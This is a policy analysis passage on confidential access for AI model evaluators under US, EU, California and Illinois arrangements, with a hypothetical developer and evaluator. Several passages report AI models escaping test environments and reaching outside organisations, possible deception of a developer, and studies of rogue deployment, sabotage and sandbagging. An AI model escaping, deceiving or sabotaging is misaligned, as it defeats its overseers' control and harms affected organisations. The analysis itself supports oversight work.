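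On May 5, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. NIST says they cover research and testing before and after release. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. Alder would therefore sign with one small centre, but several agencies might use its model. Each agency would bring knowledge that improves the tests, but also more people who could leak Alder's secrets.

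The agreements also support testing in classified settings. This protects the government's test questions better than a contract with Alder could, because leaking classified material is a crime. But classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so Alder might have to put a copy of its weights on machines that the government approves. Alder could then no longer end the test by closing an account. Its staff would also need security clearances to read the questions. An engineer without a clearance might learn that the model had a dangerous ability but not which tasks revealed it, which would make the problem hard to fix.

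NIST's announcement summarises the agreements without giving their text, and the terms don't appear to have become public since. So outsiders can't tell how long the government may keep a model's answers, whether an agency may use an unreleased model for its own work, or what happens after a bad test result. Publishing these terms wouldn't help anyone steal a model's weights or cheat on a test.

### Fewer published results

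The centre used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024, it and Britain's AISI published joint results from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The centre also reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

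The centre had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). There is at least one partial exception: the AI company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a new test does not replace the centre's own reports on how particular models performed.

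Both reports that Budd cites are about Chinese models. If the government publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of American ones, the public record will be biased even if every test is conducted honestly.

The centre is also short of money and stable leadership. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

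In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

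Critics told ABC News that political pressure could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and funding. Both could happen. For Alder, a larger centre might run better tests, but a favourable result would be worth less if outsiders suspected politics had influenced it.

### What Executive Order 14409 offers developers

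On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for these abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for the work. For Alder, the process would go roughly like this:

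1. Alder asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term, because the agencies set the threshold using the classified benchmark.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.
3. If the model is covered, Alder can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
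4. Alder and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which comes before the public release. Alder wanted to launch in three weeks, so giving the government the full period would delay the launch by at least nine days, plus however long the partners had the model before the public did.

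The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what Alder would worry about. Insider risk matters because a dishonest official could do as much damage as a hacker, and limits on use would stop an agency from treating a test as free access to a new tool. But the order leaves the specific requirements to the framework.

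Section 3 also provides that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also warns that participating developers may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

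The order's biggest omission is biology. A model that correctly answered 160 of Wren's 200 questions about viruses wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can test for other dangers under its own agreements, but the order doesn't provide the same 30-day window for those tests.

### Who checks the NSA?

The director of the NSA makes the final decision on whether a model meets a standard that the NSA helped set. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch mistakes. Alder might dispute a decision that its model was covered, but would have to do so without seeing the benchmark.

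Sharing the results would help, and the order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd reads this as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing is appropriate. An agency worried about leaks will tend to share little, because it takes the blame for a leak while the developer suffers most of the harm from a mistaken decision.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. They could give a second opinion without the benchmark going to a commercial company. However, the Defense Department sponsors several of them and also contains the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Those centres would therefore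 be less independent of the NSA than of Alder.

The other agencies may not be much of a check on the NSA either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials.

### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could restrict a model by other means. According to a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive under export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only for organisations that the government had approved. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

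The ban on licensing in section 3 didn't prevent this, because the ban limits only what that section authorises. Developers that watched the episode may now think that declining a voluntary test is risky. A government that can stop a release within hours has more bargaining power than METR or Apollo, even if it never mentions that power.

This might produce deeper access than the developer would offer freely, which could benefit the public. But it also makes the order's promises about confidentiality and use less reassuring to the developer. Alder would be reluctant to accuse an agency of breaking those promises if the government could delay Alder's next model.

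### A framework that the largest companies saw first

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the agencies had finished the framework by their August deadline, but did not describe its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework isn't. An official reportedly said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

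*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework. White House staff went over the framework with employees of leading technology companies on August 4. Three people familiar with the policy then told POLITICO that it would exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these models were less capable than the best American ones.

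The exemption makes sense if the aim is to examine the most capable models first, and Chinese developers of open models would probably not volunteer anyway. But testing before release matters more for an open model, because its developer can't withdraw the weights or restore safeguards that users have removed. The exemption will be harder to defend if open models become as good at hacking as today's best closed ones.

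More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the discussions, and that the coalition thinks the secrecy favours the largest companies. A developer that has read the rules can plan its launch around the review, prepare the right security measures and propose its own trusted partners. A start-up that hasn't read them has to guess what they require, so investors may prefer a company that has.

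The exemption for open models probably reduces this disadvantage for some of the excluded companies, but they still shouldn't have to learn from anonymous sources whether a government review applies to them. The companies' customers are affected too, because early access to a model that finds software flaws could help one bank fix its systems before another. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so businesses can tell why they were accepted or refused.

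There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks and threshold could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which attacks worry American agencies most. Some of the framework might also deserve protection, such as details of how agencies store unreleased models, which would help someone steal them. Officials may also want to revise new procedures privately before the public treats them as settled.

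These reasons don't justify withholding everything. Protect Democracy is seeking the framework's text, the participants, the terms and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government has also shown the framework to the companies with the most to gain from finding loopholes in it, so, as with FrontierMath, the most interested parties had information that the public didn't.

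Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. The group supports rigorous testing but fears that officials could use secret rules to reward some companies and punish others (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later, Marcus wrote that the government had handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

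The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework still appeared unpublished in early December 2026. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the order's protections for developers have any force, or whether the agencies have promised to do anything when a model fails.

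### Britain's institute and the American request to go first

AISI belongs to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. American developers have given it details of their safety filters but often little time to test their models.

AISI publishes research, such as its work with FAR.AI on sandbagging, and gives away its testing software, Inspect. It also publishes some results for particular models but withholds commercial secrets and details that could threaten national security. AISI makes more public than CAISI currently does, though readers still have to trust its choice of what to release.

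AISI's access became less certain in September 2026. After Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. Press reports that month also said Washington had asked developers to let American agencies test first. It isn't clear how much this request explains AISI's exclusion. Anthropic had also paused some outside cybersecurity testing after the incident in August.

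Asking developers to let the American agencies test first could have a similar effect to asking them to shut Britain out, though it sounds milder. Suppose the American agencies take 30 days and AISI then takes the 20 business days (four weeks) that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Testing in sequence would take 58 days, while testing at the same time would take 30. Even if AISI accepted one week, the total would be 37 days. Dropping the second government would be an obvious way for a developer in a hurry to save time.

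Losing AISI would matter even if the American tests were excellent, because different evaluators make different mistakes. If each government independently had a 60% chance of finding a particular serious problem, at least one would find it 84% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because the two governments share some methods and would both miss some of the same problems.

American officials could reasonably reply that each additional evaluator is another place a model could leak from. If they suspected that a model could break into military systems, they might also want time to fix those systems before any foreign government, even a close ally, had the model. This argument is strongest for tests of hacking ability and much weaker for tests of whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

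### When the evaluator wants the capability

A government often has uses for a model beyond testing it, whereas Wren has no other use for Alder's. This brings the problem closer to Arrow's original market, where the person inspecting the secret also wants to own it. For example, the NSA both protects American systems and collects foreign intelligence, and a model that is good at finding security flaws would help with both.

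The government also wants to use frontier models itself. On June 5, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. In October, he named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as his AI czar, Reuters reported. The same part of the government may therefore help decide both how dangerous a model is and how to use it.

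Testing a model's hacking ability can uncover valuable software flaws. Suppose an agency has Alder's model for 30 days, tries it on widely used software and finds 20 serious flaws that nobody knew about. At the $50,000 to $100,000 each that Canal quoted to Axios, buying those flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The agency would still know about them after Alder ended its access. It could report them to the software's makers to fix, or keep some secret for spying.

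To prevent this, Alder would need an agreement that limited testing to copies of software built for the purpose, or required the agency to report every flaw the model found. Protecting its weights wouldn't prevent it. The order mentions limits on use, but it isn't public whether the framework contains anything that specific.

A government's interest in using a model can also make the developer more willing to cooperate, because a test may serve as a demonstration for a large customer. A government that wants to buy Alder's future models also has a reason to protect the current one. As with private evaluators, repeated dealings could make government evaluators more lenient, particularly if their colleagues are already waiting to use the model.

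The results are also harder to interpret. An independent evaluator would treat exceptional hacking ability as a danger, but an intelligence agency could also use it, and may want the model kept from the public for either reason. If officials ask Alder to delay its release, outsiders can't tell whether the officials want to give hospitals time to repair their systems or to preserve an advantage over China.

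Rivalry between governments can also make a test result sensitive, even if the result contains no instructions. If a rival government learned that a model could break into power stations, for example, it might put more effort into building a similar one. A government may therefore have a sincere security reason to hide a finding that the public needs, and an enclave that released only the score would not solve the problem.

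Other countries are then in much the same position as the public. Britain may have to accept, without seeing the evidence, an American assurance about a model that British hospitals and banks will use. If Britain insists on its own test, the United States may suspect that British intelligence wants the capability too. Allies could reduce this suspicion by testing the model together, on machines that neither could use for anything else, and sharing only the results.

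Within one government, the best remedy is probably to separate the people who test a model from those who want to use it. A civilian centre could borrow specialists from the NSA while forbidding them to take flaws or transcripts back to their agency. This rule would be hard to enforce because specialists can't forget what they have seen, but it would still be easier to trust than the arrangement in the order, which lets the head of an agency that conducts hacking operations make the decision about a model's hacking ability.

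## Laws that compel access

A law can require a developer to allow an evaluation, but it doesn't make the evaluator's computers harder to hack, and the developer still decides how helpful to be.

In the invented example used earlier to compare depths of access, the developer gained $15 million by giving black-box access and lost $55 million by giving white-box access. An expected fine of more than $70 million for refusing would lead it to give white-box access. If its annual sales were $20 billion, a 12% chance of being fined 3% of sales would be enough. But white-box access had the lowest combined payoff for the developer and the public, because it made leaks most likely. A law that forces the deepest access can therefore do more harm than good unless the regulator is better at keeping secrets than the evaluator in that example.

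### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The Commission can request the documents that the Act requires these companies to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying.

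*Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office test the model. The office may do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

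These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Three evaluators couldn't read all the records from one incident at OpenAI, so a unit of this size will have to choose which cases to examine.

Detailed rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, as well as the ability to change the model's state while it runs and every level of access that employees have. This goes further than AL3, the deepest access level that Charnock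 and colleagues proposed. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a simple test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice shouldn't require the weights.

The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. If Wren tested Alder's model for the Commission, the Commission could make Alder stop recording Wren's questions, a protection Wren could not secure by contract alone. Wren might also be able to check that Alder had complied, since the Commission can inspect the machines that host the model.

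But Alder relies on the same logs to catch leaks, and they help staff notice if a model tries to escape during a test. The rules allow the Commission to switch off logging only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. A sensible compromise would be for Alder to log file transfers and network traffic but not the questions and answers.

### Secrecy duties on the evaluators

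Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must guard it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission extends these duties to its outside experts and can dismiss an expert whose security is inadequate. The experts must also obey the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which applies even after people leave their posts.

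These duties are stronger than a non-disclosure agreement with a small non-profit, but they can't make an expert forget what she learned or stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking her. A regulator that kept copies of several developers' weights would be an especially attractive target, so the Commission would do better to test models on the developers' machines where it can.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer concerned, or any other, in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but it could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

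### Letting the accused see the evidence

Suppose Wren's test leads the Commission to propose fining Alder. Alder's right to defend itself includes knowing the evidence, which may contain Wren's secrets or another company's. To protect those secrets, the Commission's rules let Alder's representatives see more of the evidence than Alder itself can.

Alder gets every document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with other people's business secrets blacked out, and at least 21 days to reply. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts normally get the whole file without redactions, though the Commission may let them see it only at its offices. They must not share its contents with Alder. If they go to work for Alder or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the secret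 documents.

This could help settle disputes over secret tests. Alder could hire an independent virologist to check Wren's answer key and raise any mistakes with the Commission, without Alder seeing the questions. But she might not be allowed to see the test either. The right to see the file doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, which might include a test that its own expert wrote. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold other documents if disclosing them would do too much harm.

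Anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission, including an evaluator, agrees that it may show them to the accused company under these rules. If the Commission asks an evaluator to mark its business secrets and the evaluator doesn't, the Commission may treat the documents as containing none.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before release. They don't have to do this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The evaluators must have "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues defined their access levels partly to clarify that word.

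The code also forbids signatories from training models on the evaluators' prompts or the models' answers without permission. This rule is meant to protect Wren's questions, but Wren would again have to trust Alder to follow it. Alder also still chooses the evaluator, so it could pick one with easy tests. The Commission's power to appoint its own expert is a useful check on this.

### Can the Commission reach a model before its release?

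The first serious test of these powers came from the Hugging Face incident and a similar one, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office's first requests to leading developers included a question about whether their models run in environments they can't break out of.

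On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

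Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under Recital 25, the exemption includes research aimed at making a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. A dangerous model that a company used only for its own research might therefore fall outside Article 92.

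The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Apollo Research says the EU AI Act arguably applies once a company deploys a system internally, even if outsiders can't use it.

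The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well, even though the agents affected real organisations.

The Commission's position seems strongest when a model eventually goes on sale, because the developer has to show that it managed the risks throughout development. It is weaker for a model that never leaves the company. The release date also matters. Stan reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke out was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the testing came before release.

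If the exemption covers all internal testing, the Commission can't compel access to a model before its release. Developers could also avoid compelled access to their most dangerous models by not selling them.

### Published plans in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure by developers. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a model that nobody outside the company has used. But the law gives California no general power to test the model and check whether a summary is right.

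*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The report also lists choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

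Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better reporting of serious incidents. Both gaps are on the "verify" side. Knowledge about checking developers moves between companies and governments as people change jobs. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives the summaries, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

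Illinois has largely copied California's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a careless auditor let a thief copy Alder's weights, Alder might have no incident to report until someone got hurt. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

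### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. But the developer can restrict how the auditor takes notes, forbid copying and require the auditor to read everything on the premises. These restrictions resemble those for reading source code in patent lawsuits, and they suit an audit with a narrow question.

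The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, not whether the model is dangerous. Suppose Alder's framework promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The auditor could check that Wren ran the test and that Alder considered the result, without testing the model. But if the framework promised only a weak test, Alder could pass the audit by running that test every year.

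The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Even so, a developer that disliked one auditor's report could hire someone more lenient the next year. Having the state appoint the auditor would reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient.

The auditor may see more than the government does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and it can redact the report even when officials ask to see it. This means a secret could leak from fewer places, but it also makes it harder for the state to judge the auditor's work.

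The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. A company determined to hide something could treat the penalty as a business expense, though a public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more.

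Other governments are considering similar duties. California was still seeking mandatory audits in October 2026, according to a News From The States article from that year, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, but does not appear to have enacted them. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) describes an Australian bill that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. The bill had not passed by November 11. Australian officials had cited an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal.

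### From a regulator's files to a competitor's

Public-records law can let competitors see information that a company gives to a government. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. Suppose Alder sends an agency a description of its safeguards and a newspaper requests it. If the agency releases the document, Alder's competitors can read it too.

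An exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Courts used to interpret "confidential" narrowly. A company forced to hand over information usually had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that the owner of commercial information prove substantial competitive harm for it to count as confidential. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from food stamps, and the court allowed the department to withhold the figures. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

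This makes it safer for Alder to hand over its methods, particularly if it first gets a written promise of confidentiality. It also rewards secrecy, because a developer that has often published its safety tests will find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps them private. Three justices would have required a company to show that releasing the information would cause it genuine harm. That requirement seems better suited to AI testing, since developers may want to hide embarrassing findings as well as methods that competitors could copy.

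The exemption fits a government's own findings less well. If a federal evaluator runs its own test and finds that Alder's model can help make a weapon, that result didn't come from Alder, so the agency might need a different exemption to withhold it, such as the one for classified information.

States can avoid some of these arguments by exempting whole categories of documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law. Illinois's SB 315 does the same for similar documents, and for any unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes that reach the state. But Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, and federal law would then determine whether a copy is released.

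Blanket exemptions make developers more willing to be frank, but outsiders use public-records requests to check on regulators, as Protect Democracy tried to do with the secret American testing framework. If every incident report is exempt, the public can't easily find out whether officials read the reports or acted on them. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

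| Law or code | Who may look | At what | Secrecy duty | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | Documents, the model, its weights and code, and the machines that host it | Article 78 and professional secrecy under the EU treaty | Neither article requires the Commission to publish its findings |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | The model, with "appropriate" access | Mainly the developer's contract with the evaluator | Summaries, if publishing them helps to assess or reduce systemic risks |
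| California SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | Summaries of internal risks, and incident reports | Exemption from public-records requests | The developer's framework and a report on each new model |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires; officials get a redacted report | Materials needed to judge compliance | The developer's security rules and exemptions from public-records requests | The framework, reports on new models, a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
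| Australia's bill | Independent evaluators | Frontier models | Unclear | Unclear |

### How much will a compelled developer help?

A developer that has to answer questions can still answer them narrowly, send thousands of pages without pointing out the important ones, or have its lawyers approve every conversation with an engineer. The AI Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers, but the Commission first has to notice that something is missing. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

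Legal duties may also change what developers write down. An engineer who knows that a regulator can demand her notes may raise a worry in conversation instead. The regulator then gets less complete documents, and the company may have a poorer record to learn from. SB 53 and SB 315 both protect whistleblowers, which helps because employees can report what the documents leave out.

Even a severe order may come too late. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can respond to a market restriction by arguing that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, for example by restricting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems.

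Voluntary access can produce better cooperation than a legal demand, as when OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research records that the two evaluators had found missing. Legal powers are probably most useful when they give developers a reason to offer good access before anyone orders it. Article 92 allows for this by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model. A developer that offered too little in those talks would risk a formal demand for its weights.

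## Who decides what is published

An evaluator that has studied a developer from the inside, by invitation or under a legal order, knows things its readers don't. This creates a second stage of the disclosure paradox. Suppose Wren has finished evaluating Alder's model and has a well-founded opinion of it. Wren got its evidence by promising to keep most of it secret, so it can't prove its claim to outsiders without breaking that promise.

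Alder usually marks what must stay secret, because it knows best which details would help a competitor. But it could also redact details that would embarrass it, and readers could not tell from the redactions which reason applied.

### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four amounts of public disclosure:

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can infer |
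|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place |
| A statement naming the developer, the purpose and the dates | The developer let someone look, but the evaluator may have found anything |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | What the evaluator concluded and how well placed it was to judge, but not whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
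| A detailed report that adds the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence |

A bare statement that a company took part in an external evaluation can mislead, because a company that did badly can publish the same sentence as one that did well. Charnock and colleagues warn that readers may take participation as a sign of good practice. Summaries create disputes about what to leave out. For example, a developer may want to omit a near miss that caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

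Some agreements also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication. If 100 companies undergo assessments, 30 of them have serious problems, and half of those 30 withdraw without anyone knowing, the public sees 85 reports. Even if every report is accurate, the record is too favourable, because only 15 of the 85 (about 18%) describe serious problems, while the true share is 30%.

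Charnock and colleagues describe a milder clause under which the purpose and dates of each assessment still become public. Readers would see 15 assessments with no findings and could ask why. The developer would then have to give a reason, even if only that the findings contained too many secrets.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tested a different division of control. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The process had four steps:

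1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also answered a detailed questionnaire about the models' abilities, how staff used AI and how the company monitored it.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

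METR therefore controlled the conclusions, though not many of the facts, which remained under the companies' control. This was a gain in independence, because METR had previously had to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the broad access let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

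But any company could withdraw without public disclosure until it had approved some non-public information for the report. So readers know which four companies finished the process, but not whether any others started it.

Combining the companies in one report also made it hard for readers to find out which one has the weakest monitoring, which they might want to know when deciding whose products to buy. A company could ask METR to make its information anonymous, which probably made the information easier to approve, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

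### What a redaction statement tells the reader

METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't learn this from the redacted text itself.

Suppose Wren concludes from ten pieces of evidence that Alder's monitoring is weak, and Alder removes three of them. A reader can't tell whether those three were minor details or the only good evidence Wren had. Wren can state whether the other seven would have led it to the same conclusion. If they would have, the reader can judge those seven on their merits. If not, the reader knows that the conclusion rests on Wren's word. Either way, the reader learns how much the hidden evidence matters without learning what it is. This is similar to a zero-knowledge proof, except that the reader has to trust Wren's honesty and judgement.

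The statement can also discourage a developer from cutting bad news. If Alder removes the most damaging evidence, Wren can announce that Alder removed something important, and people may imagine something worse than what was cut.

An evaluator can also describe what kinds of material the developer removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances METR had requested, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

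A weakness of redaction statements is that someone has to decide which cuts are important enough to mention. METR's Frontier Risk Report mentioned only the cuts that METR considered highly relevant, and acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without notice in the text. A dozen such cuts could matter together even if each is unimportant alone.

The statement also covers only the question the evaluator set out to answer. A passage that is irrelevant to whether agents could go rogue might matter a great deal to an insurer. And the statement can't cover evidence that the developer never showed the evaluator.

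### Reading the passages that others can't

Developers also remove passages from the reports they publish on the risks of their own models. Anthropic said it cut text from one such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. It asked the reviewers who saw the full version to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

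In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage human work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identified two redacted subjects that mattered to its assessment: the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, compared with an earlier model, and the differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but recommended a public summary. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase. Readers still didn't get the number, but they learned that METR had taken it into account.

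For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR asked what kind of material they contained, whether the stated reasons for the cuts were accurate, whether the cuts balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

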